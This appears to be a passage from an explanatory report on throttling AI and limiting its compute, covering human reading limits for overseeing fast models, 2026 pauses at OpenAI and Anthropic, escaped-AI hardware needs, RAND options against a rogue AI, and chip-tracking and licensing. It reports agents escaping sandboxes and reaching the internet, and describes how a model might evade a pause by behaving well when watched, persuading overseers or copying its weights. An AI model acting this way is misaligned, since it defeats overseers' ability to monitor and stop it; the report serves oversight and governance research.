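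The slowdown is meant to give people time to supervise the AI. The plan's author does not claim that slow hardware would keep a superintelligence under control indefinitely, since it might eventually find a way onto faster machines. The plan fails if the overseers, like Vinge's fast dog, can't understand what the AI is doing however much time they have. The StarCraft games do not settle whether they could, because the games tested whether a slow model could win, and nobody was trying to understand its plans.

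At 750 tokens per second, GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode writes about 34,000 words per minute. Someone who reads 250 words per minute covers about 5.6 tokens per second, so reading this one stream as it is written would take about 135 people. For one person to keep up, the model would have to run about 135 times slower.

| Tokens per second | Words per minute | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 250 | 1 |
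| 54 | 2,430 | 10 |
| 750 | 33,750 | 135 |
| 17,000 | 765,000 | 3,060 |

Reading the 750-token stream day and night would take 567 people working 40 hours a week. A thousand copies of a model running at Astra's standard speed would need nearly 10,000 people reading at the same time.

Slowing the model to 5.6 tokens per second would let one reader follow its reasoning, but a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would then take 30 minutes instead of 13 seconds. The operator could also let the model think at full speed but forbid it to act until someone had read its reasoning. This would take only 13 seconds longer. Slowing the model mainly helps when it acts as it thinks, because a reader can then interrupt before it gets far.

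Understanding a model's output takes more than reading the words. People usually read ordinary prose at 250 words per minute, but if a reader needed ten times as long to check a difficult proof or a piece of software, the model would have to slow down to about one token every two seconds. Hiring more people doesn't fully solve this, because each of the 135 readers would see less than 1% of the text, and a plan could look harmless in every part but be dangerous as a whole. A model may also do some of its reasoning inside its layers without writing it down.

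A slow model may still have harmful plans. At 5.6 tokens per second, it would produce words faster than people speak, writing about 360,000 a day, as many as several novels. If it were trying to mislead its overseers, it could work on this around the clock.

Weaker AIs could read far more than people can. The Taalas chip could write over 300 tokens for every one that Astra writes at standard speed, and slowing Astra tenfold would increase that to more than 3,000. The proposal has yet to establish whether a model as small as the one on that chip could use the extra time to recognise a bad plan by Astra.

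### What slowing down costs

A slower model is less useful to customers. If a model wrote only as fast as people read, a 1,000-token answer would take three minutes, compared with 19 seconds at Astra's standard speed. Throttling would take away speed that OpenAI and Anthropic have charged extra for.

Slowing each conversation doesn't have to leave chips idle, because they can handle other conversations during the pauses. But running fewer copies or halting the system reduces how much work a company can sell, and that loss matters most when demand exceeds supply. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra had strained its computing capacity, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

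A developer that slows down may also give its rivals the lead. The notes for *Superintelligence 13* point out that restrictions such as stunting may only delay a dangerous AI, since someone less careful can build an unrestricted AI that overtakes the restricted one. They compare this to slowing AI research, which helps in the short term but is not a solution. The value of the delay depends on how people use it, for example to find better ways to make an AI safe.

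This disagreement shaped the debate about pausing in late 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up, but it did not call for a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

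Lifland (2026) responds to Amodei's essay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a post for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI. Lifland welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland concludes that the two countries would probably have to slow down together, and that if negotiations failed, the United States should develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei and Lifland both accept that a rival limits how long one developer can wait, but they disagree about how much time safety requires.

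### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI withheld compute from its own models several times in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. The pause came too late to stop the attack. OpenAI then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.

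In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused some training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for good results, on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold, and the company later said it had lifted the hold on 28 August. OpenAI wrote that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

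The August pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI's business. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai, says that OpenAI's revenue had grown 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. Investors were reportedly disappointed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon and said that the pause would affect later ones. Liu also reports that some online commenters suspect developers might start to use safety pauses as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such an excuse from a real safety pause.

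By 11 September, Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rival companies. OpenAI paused alone later that month, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

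During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before it resumed training. The company also cut the models off from the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported this on 23 October, the day OpenAI announced the resumption. In its November statement, OpenAI said that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other developers followed comparable standards.

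OpenAI says it can now stop a research model within 35 seconds of deciding to, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. In that time, a model could write about 1,900 tokens at Astra's standard speed, or 26,000 at 750 tokens per second. A person would need almost 80 minutes to read 26,000 tokens. The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to notice a problem and decide to act.

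In August, Anthropic reported in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On 30 November, it announced that it was delaying the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company needed time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company continued smaller-scale research and that Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

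Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it wholly inadequate. He supposes that once such self-improvement takes off, models might need only six more generations to reach the level of capability he fears, in which case the waits would add 84 days in total.

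Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a programmer, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because the company alone knew the original date and will decide when training may start. It adds that Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. But it accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market listing prospectus, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

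These cases are good evidence that developers can withhold compute for days or weeks, and that they will sometimes do so even when it sets them back. They are weaker evidence that a developer would give up a large part of its business, or stay paused for a year while rivals continued. Most of the measures postponed training future models, which does not slow the models already in use. OpenAI did stop running some models for research, but neither company responded by making a model think more slowly.

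Nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that a model tried to prevent a pause. A system could try to avoid one by behaving well whenever people were watching, so that they saw no reason to stop it, or by persuading them that they would lose too much by stopping it. It could also try to copy itself elsewhere. In OpenAI's tests during the September pause, agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. If a model escaped like this and copied its weights to someone else's computers, the copy would keep running even if the developer shut down its own data centre.

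## Could an AI outside its developers' control be starved of compute?

People could starve an AI outside its developers' control of compute only if it needed more hardware than it could get. Today's most capable models need at least a server full of data-centre chips, so they would stop running without access to those chips. But the world has millions of these chips, and running an AI of any given ability takes fewer of them each year.

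An AI can be outside its developers' control without having escaped. Meta, Moonshot and other companies publish the weights of some models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run those models, and the developers cannot take back copies that others have downloaded.

### How much computation does human-level thought need?

The human brain gives a rough idea of how much computation is enough for a capable mind. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating it:

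- Count the signals that pass between brain cells each second, and multiply by the arithmetic it takes to reproduce the effect of each one.
- Take a part of the brain whose job software can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole brain.
- Work out how much computing the brain could possibly do on its energy supply, given the minimum energy that physics requires. This gives an upper limit.

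Carlsmith found estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough. He put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

An H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion (about 2 × 10¹⁵) operations per second at 8-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The RTX 4090, a gaming card that fits in a home computer, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³. Dividing these speeds by the estimates for the brain gives how many minds each amount of hardware could run at human speed. The last column covers roughly the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025.

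| FLOP/s per mind | One RTX 4090 | Eight H100s | 1,000 H100s | 20 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 8 | 1,600 | 200,000 | 4 billion |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.8 | 160 | 20,000 | 400 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.08 | 16 | 2,000 | 40 million |
| 10¹⁷ | under 0.001 | 0.16 | 20 | 400,000 |
| 10²¹ | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.002 | 40 |

A value of 0.08 means the card would take about 12 days to do one day of human thinking. If a mind needed 10²¹ FLOP/s, running it would take half a million H100s, and governments could probably find and shut down every site able to run such a mind. If it needed 10¹³ FLOP/s, a single gaming card could run eight such minds.

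The table counts only arithmetic. Carlsmith stresses that a computer would also need enough memory, fast access to it and the right software, which may be very hard to create. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strength of every connection in his brain simulation, so his program had to recreate them at every step. Storing them would fill the memory of about 125,000 H100s. But the estimates are of how much arithmetic would be enough, and software that works differently from a brain might need less.

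Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the true figure is near the bottom of the range. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never reach general human-level intelligence and that a different kind of AI eventually will. The human brain's design is small enough to fit in the genome, yet people with that same design invented farming, science and computers. He infers that there must be a fairly simple learning method that nobody has found yet. He guesses that an AI using it could think at human level and speed on something like one gaming graphics card, and could even do all its learning on that card.

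His earlier post *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, roughly the speed of an RTX 4090, "a very conservative upper bound". A commenter objected that the card reaches such speeds only when multiplying full grids of numbers. In a brain, only a few connections are active at any moment, and a graphics chip handles such scattered work much less efficiently.

The argument from the genome also doesn't establish Byrnes's estimate. A short design can produce something that takes a lot of computation to run, because most of what an adult knows comes from years of learning, not the genome. His estimate therefore depends on the count of signals in the brain, which experts disagree about widely. But if he is right, trying to starve an AI of compute would be almost hopeless. He expects that tens of thousands of people or groups would be able to train such an AI, and that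 governments would gain little from knowing where the giant data centres are.

### What a card, a server and a thousand chips can run

Memory usually determines the minimum hardware needed to run today's language models. Google's Gemma 4 31B, with 31 billion parameters, takes up 15.5 gigabytes if each weight is stored in four bits, so it fits on an RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes. At the same precision, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with a trillion parameters, takes up 500 gigabytes and needs a server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes in total. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs at least 18 H100s for its weights alone.

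Developers of the leading closed models do not publish how many chips each running instance uses. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* mentioned a rumour that each instance of GPT-4 used 128 H100s, though one instance would have served many users at once.

The gaming card reads about a terabyte per second from its memory, so it can read the 31-billion-parameter model 65 times per second. One copy of the model would therefore write up to 65 tokens per second, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra's standard speed, although it is far less capable than Astra. The card could do the arithmetic for about 20 conversations at that speed at once, but it would have only 8.5 gigabytes of memory left for their working data, so it would probably manage fewer.

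By Erdil's formula, a server with eight H100s can run Llama 3 70B at 155 tokens per second. It could run up to 300 copies at that speed by handling their requests together, again if the chips had enough memory for the copies' working data.

With 1,000 H100s, an operator could fill 125 such servers and run up to 37,500 copies. But spreading a single copy over all 1,000 chips would slow it down. Erdil's formula gives 19.6 milliseconds per token, or 51 tokens per second, a third of the speed on eight chips. The chips would spend almost all of that time exchanging messages.

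An escaped model cut from 1,000 chips to a single server of eight could run far fewer copies, but each could think as fast as before. It would slow down sharply only if it no longer had a whole server. An ordinary home computer might read 70 gigabytes per second from its main memory, so it would need two seconds for each token of Llama 3 70B. Linking many home computers would not solve this if they split every multiplication the way a server's chips do. Each token requires 320 multiplications in sequence, so if each message between homes took 20 milliseconds, the messages alone would take over six seconds per token.

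For current models, then, the important question is whether an AI can get and keep a server. Additional hardware mainly lets it run more copies.

### How quickly the requirement falls

Better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation every year. Genewein and colleagues review estimates that the computation needed for training falls by a factor of about three to six per year. For running a finished model, they use a conservative estimate of a factor of three per year, based on models with published weights.

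If the number of chips needed to run a system fell by a factor of three each year, a system that needs 1,000 chips today would need 111 in two years, 12 in four and fewer than two in six. If the number fell by a factor of six each year, the system would need 28 chips in two years and one in just under four.

Chips also get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues combine the threefold improvement in running costs with a 1.5-fold annual improvement in hardware, and conclude that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. The price companies charge for AI that achieves a fixed test score has fallen faster, by a factor of five to 13 a year since 2023, but this partly reflects competition between sellers.

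These rates are uncertain, especially for running models, because the measurements cover only a few years, and so short a trend is weak evidence about the next ten. The rates also describe the fall in arithmetic and cost better than the fall in memory, which may be slower.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. Suppose a dangerous closed model needs 100 chips to run. Its developer can guard the weights, but if the lag stays short, anyone will be able to download a comparable model within months. If the number of chips needed then falls by two-thirds each year, a model with the same abilities will run on a single server in a little over two years.

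The most capable AI of 2032 may still not fit on a gaming card. Genewein and colleagues note that more advanced systems may need much more compute, and that people may need the best systems most in contests against an opponent, such as defending computers from attack. An AI that has to get past the latest defences may therefore still need a large cluster in 2032, even if a model with today's abilities needs only a gaming card.

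### How many chips are there, and who has them?

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Perhaps only 12 to 16 million of these H100-equivalents were running, because buyers need three to six months to install new chips. The total tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026.

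Twenty million H100s perform about 4 × 10²² operations per second, or about 0.5% of Erdil's estimate for all human brains combined. That estimate, 8 × 10²⁴, multiplies eight billion people by 10¹⁵ operations per second each.

A few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has about a quarter, and Chinese companies together have just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The remaining 24% is nearly five million H100-equivalents, but it includes large operators such as xAI, so much of it is also in big data centres.

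These figures do not show how much hardware lies outside large, watched data centres. They leave out gaming cards, which matter if Byrnes is right, and chips smuggled into China despite American export controls. Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate that more than 100,000 advanced chips reached China this way in 2024. That would be only about 0.5% of the world's stock, but a hundred times as many chips as in the example above.

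The big companies that own the chips also don't necessarily supervise what runs on them, since they rent many of them to customers. The leading AI developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest was used for many other kinds of work, from recommending videos to biology research. A government trying to find one unwanted program would have to search through all of it.

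Electricity use makes large clusters easier to find. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the AI chips Epoch AI counted worldwide needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. At 700 watts each, 1,000 H100s draw as much power as about 550 average American homes, before cooling. Eight H100s draw 5.6 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an office building.

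Denying an AI 99.9% of the world's chips would still leave it with 20,000 H100-equivalents. By Carlsmith's central estimate, these could run 40,000 minds at human speed. If a few thousand capable copies are enough to do serious harm, preventing that harm by starving the AI of compute would mean denying it more than 99.9% of chips.

### Could an AI get the hardware?

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, METR, 2024) analysed the danger of AIs that copy themselves. It found no decisive barrier to such AIs growing into a large population once they were capable enough. It reached this conclusion by reasoning about each stage of the process, not by experiment.

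The UK AI Security Institute has tested some of the necessary abilities. Its researchers Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, 86 tasks in 20 groups that cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights, running them on new hardware and keeping them running. They tested five leading models in 2025 and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that the models succeeded at many parts and were improving rapidly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks, counting a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded.

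By December 2025, two newer models had exceeded 60% on the institute's self-replication tests. The institute had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously, and considered an attempt unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

An AI would have to complete all the stages, so a high score on separate tasks overstates its chances. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages and only one try, it would complete all four 13% of the time. An AI that could keep trying would do better. The tests are good evidence that the danger was low in 2025 and rising, but the models tested are now far behind the best, so the results are poor evidence about late 2026.

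### Would an escaped AI be too slow to matter?

The hardware engineer who commented on Erdil's post expected an escaped AI to be "effectively dead" on ordinary computers, because its pursuers might think a million times faster than it could. His argument assumes that a better design could not make up for such a large shortage of compute. He pointed out that language models' performance depends mainly on their size and the amount of training data, and that changes to their design have made little difference.

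Another commenter replied that this evidence covers only small changes to one family of designs. The brain seems to learn from far less data than a language model, and GPT-2 saw a lot of arithmetic in training but did not learn to add reliably. Much better designs may therefore exist, and an AI might find one.

The engineer also expected AI to undergo five to ten major design changes, each requiring new chips, as happened in computer graphics. An AI built for the latest chips might run thousands of times slower on anything else. His critic answered that an AI skilled at software research could adapt itself to older chips, and that the new ones might be widespread by then.

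At present, specialised hardware gives defenders a speed advantage far smaller than a million-fold. A copy of GPT-5.6 Sol on ordinary servers might think 14 times more slowly than defenders using OpenAI's Ultrafast mode.

Defenders have a much larger advantage in numbers. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) points out that a rogue AI might have to scrounge for resources on scattered devices while its pursuers could use whole data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025, about 1,700 times as much as an escaped AI with 1,000 chips would have.

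Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power came with about 242 rating points in chess. If the contest with the AI resembled chess, the defenders' advantage in compute would be worth about 780 points, enough to win almost every game. But the defenders also need those chips to serve customers, and they have to protect millions of systems, while an attacker can look for a single weak one. Their extra compute helps only if they can use enough of it against the AI in time.

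An escaped AI could narrow this gap with more efficient software, but the ratio stays the same if developers get the same improvements. If software efficiency triples each year, a 1,700-fold shortage equals almost seven years of progress. To close the gap, the AI would have to get that far ahead by itself, while competing with developers who have far more chips for experiments. Even shared improvements could let the AI do more harm each year with the hardware it has, because some harmful plans take a fixed amount of thought. For example, even if the police also had better computers, a fraud that needs a month of planning would take less computing to plan.

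A slow AI could also wait to become faster. Suppose it runs at a hundredth of human speed, and better algorithms make it three times faster each year. It would reach human speed on the same hardware in a little over four years. But if the world's stock of chips kept tripling every year, everyone else would by then have 100 times as much hardware and the same better algorithms. Waiting could make the AI capable enough for a particular plan, but it would also make the AI weaker relative to defenders who keep adding hardware.

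People also can't starve an AI of compute if the owner of a data centre wants to run it. The owner might do so for payment, out of sympathy or because they believe the AI is harmless, and a government might do so to gain an advantage over a rival. The operator could slow the AI down, but the people it threatened would have to persuade or force the operator to act. This is a serious gap in the argument that escaped AIs will be slow, because an AI would need only one willing owner with a few servers.

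Defenders also have to know that an uncontrolled AI exists before they can starve it of compute. In a RAND exercise, people playing the US president's security advisers had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that identifying the attacker emerged as a key need, and that the players did not learn uncontrolled AIs were responsible until the second round, set about a week later. The organisers chose that delay, so it does not show how long identification would take in a real attack.

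The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is better evidence. OpenAI's agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), a commentary from the office of Rep. Lieu, an American congressman. Their developer was well equipped and had good reason to watch them, so an AI that nobody knew was missing might run unchecked for longer.

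Developers are trying to automate their response to suspicious behaviour by AI. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are building layers of defences to detect such behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Axios notes that a company can turn off individual servers, but a powerful AI runs on many machines, so turning off one would not stop it. Automated shutdown systems could quickly cut off compute to an AI on the company's own network, but not to a copy running on someone else's.

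### What if it had already spread around the world?

Vermeer examined the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, can survive without people and threatens them on a huge scale. He asked what the United States could do alone and at short notice, and considered detonating nuclear weapons in space, shutting down the internet and using specialised AIs to fight the rogue one.

A nuclear explosion high above the ground creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components. But buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal walls cuts it to a tenth. Large data centres may be among the better-protected targets. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how well an attack would work without trying one.

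It would also take many weapons. Vermeer estimates that a strong pulse across the mainland United States would need 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would need about 150. The attack would probably do great damage to the electrical grids people would need to keep fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers could mistake it for a first strike and retaliate. If the AI had backups or shielded machines, it might recover better than its opponents. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for success could ever hold at once.

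The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Computers would stay on, so every copy that already had a server could keep thinking. Vermeer considers interference with the systems that direct internet traffic, or with the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. The directory looks easier for the United States to control, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are headquartered there. But many networks keep local copies of its records, and a capable AI might not need the directory at all.

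Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to disconnect it completely in any useful time. Even a partial shutdown could disrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and military communications, and people would have to hunt down the AI's remaining copies without the internet.

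Specialised AIs are the option that comes closest to starving a rogue AI of compute. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up processing time so that the rogue AI could not use it. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would look for copies of the rogue AI and remove them. These tools would do less damage to infrastructure than the other options, and Vermeer considers them more likely to work, but nobody has built one. An AI strong enough to beat an unrestrained opponent might also need so much freedom that people could lose control of it too.

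| Option | Effect on the AI's compute | Damage to people | Main doubt about effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Destroys chips or cuts their power | Wrecked grids and a risk of nuclear war | Buildings may protect the chips |
| Internet shutdown | Separates copies but leaves them running | Severe disruption of essential services | Too many alternative routes |
| Digital vermin | Uses up processing time | Infected computers, perhaps for good | The AI might remove them |
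| Hunter/killer AI | Removes copies from computers | A second AI might escape control | It might have to be as free as its target |

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to defeat an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that it is therefore essential to prevent this from happening. His paper is a preliminary study of a few extreme measures, so it does not show that starving an AI of compute would fail before the AI had spread. He deliberately left out local actions, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which he thinks would be better whenever people know where the AI is running. If it were running abroad, those actions would depend on other countries' help. Vermeer recommends that governments agree on their response before a crisis, because there may be no time to negotiate during one.

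## Could governments limit the compute available to AI worldwide?

Governments could probably limit the large clusters of chips that developers use to train and run the most capable models, because only a few companies make those chips and big clusters are hard to hide. Small groups of chips are much harder to find, and any fixed limit would become weaker each year as algorithms improve. In December 2026, the United States was close to passing a law on tracking the AI chips it exports. The law is meant to keep chips out of China and would not reduce the amount of compute worldwide.

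### Why chips are easier to control than software

Compute governance means influencing AI by controlling the hardware it needs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the first full case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which rests on four properties of compute:

- Governments can detect it, because large-scale AI often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
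- Suppliers can withhold it, because a chip is a physical object. It is much harder to keep people away from data, algorithms or trained models.
- Inspectors can measure it and check what owners report.
- A small number of companies dominate key steps in making it.

A government that controlled compute could see who is developing advanced AI and influence which systems they build. But smaller projects are harder to detect, so compute governance works best against large ones.

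In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, names the main chokepoints in the supply of AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the vast majority of AI chips, and a few companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, design them. Stopping the supply of new chips would require the cooperation of only a handful of firms.

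The United States already uses these chokepoints against China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it could legally ship there, and tells investors to expect no revenue from China. It still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue for the year to come from China.

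Smugglers get around the controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Typically, a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

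### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is meant to catch such shipments. The best-known method works in four steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that its owner cannot read.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message.
3. The chip signs the message with its key and sends it back, which proves which chip is replying.
4. The server measures how long the reply took.

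No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

*ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur and the server is in Singapore, about 310 kilometres away. Over optical cable, the reply could arrive in about three milliseconds. If a smuggler had moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, even light in a vacuum would need 17 milliseconds for the round trip, so a faster reply proves that the chip is not in Shenzhen. A slower reply is only a reason to investigate, because a busy network can also delay the reply from a chip that hasn't moved.

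Location verification is the most developed of the hardware mechanisms. Companies already use it commercially, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s. A smuggler could defeat it by extracting a chip's key and putting it in a device that stayed in Malaysia while the chip went elsewhere, so its security depends on how well the chip protects the key. It also shows only where a chip is, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting the chip over the internet.

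### Chips that need a licence to keep running

Offline licensing would go further and let a regulator switch chips off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that act as temporary passwords:

1. The regulator issues a licence for one particular chip and a fixed amount of work, and signs it with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature and starts counting the work it does.
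3. When it has done the permitted amount, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity.
4. The operator must get a new licence to restore full speed.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes an example licence that lets a chip run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles per second would use that up in just under six days. If the regulator stopped issuing licences, every chip of this kind would stop or slow down within a week. By slowing the chips instead of stopping them, the regulator could throttle AI across many data centres at once.

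In 2024, the designers of this scheme thought a version in firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could be ready within 12 months at best. An update could add it to chips already sold. They expected a more secure version in the hardware to take two to four years. Aguirre points out that similar locks already exist in other products. Apple can disable a stolen phone remotely, and Intel and IBM sell processors with capacity that they unlock later for a fee.

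Owners can defeat a firmware lock by declining to install it, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote this draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They consider remote checks immature, and think owners could probably get around them unless inspectors knew where the chips were.

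Aguirre lists two other uses for the same security features. A manufacturer could give each chip a list of the chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of clusters. It could also build in a speed limit, so that no model on the chips runs faster than a regulator allows. The speed limit is the only mechanism here that would directly limit how fast an AI thinks.

### A second processor to watch the first

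Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could enforce more detailed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that manufacturers seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which can read all the data and instructions entering or leaving the chip. This processor can encrypt its reports so that a regulator learns whether the owner followed the rules without seeing the owner's data. It could also block work that breaks the rules.

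A regulator might use such a device to count the operations in a training run and stop the run when it reaches a limit. Licensing can limit how much computing is done, but it does not show whether a given training run is forbidden or permitted.

FlexHEGs exist only as designs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls them conceptual and recommends licensing and fixed lists of connections in the meantime. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building the parts into new chips and adding them to existing ones. The enclosure has to withstand tampering by an owner who keeps the device in their own building and may have a government's resources and years to work on it.

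### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

Nvidia rejected the idea of remote shutdown in 2025, after Chinese regulators summoned its executives over possible tracking features in its H20 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The company argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its chips run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as in AI data centres, so anyone who stole control of the switch could disable all of them.

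Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip as a precedent for a kill switch. The US National Security Agency introduced this encryption device in 1993 with built-in access for the government, and security researchers soon found fundamental flaws in it. Nvidia accepts tracking and remote locking as optional software that the user controls, like the "find my phone" feature on a smartphone, and distinguishes this from a kill switch.

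Making the licensing scheme public could address the part of this objection that concerns secrecy, since buyers would know about it and independent experts could inspect the design. The danger of a single point of failure is harder to address. A stolen signing key would let thieves issue their own licences, and a failure at the regulator's office could stop every licensed chip within days. Requiring several independent signatures would make theft harder but a shutdown more likely, because any one signer could then halt every licensed chip.

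The objection hardly applies to location checks, which don't disable anything. Nvidia and other companies still argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of chips for government audits.

### What American law would require

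The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have some way of tracking their location or checking inventory. The White House's AI Action Plan supported the idea two months later. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information that chips had been diverted, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill does not require a licence lock or a kill switch.

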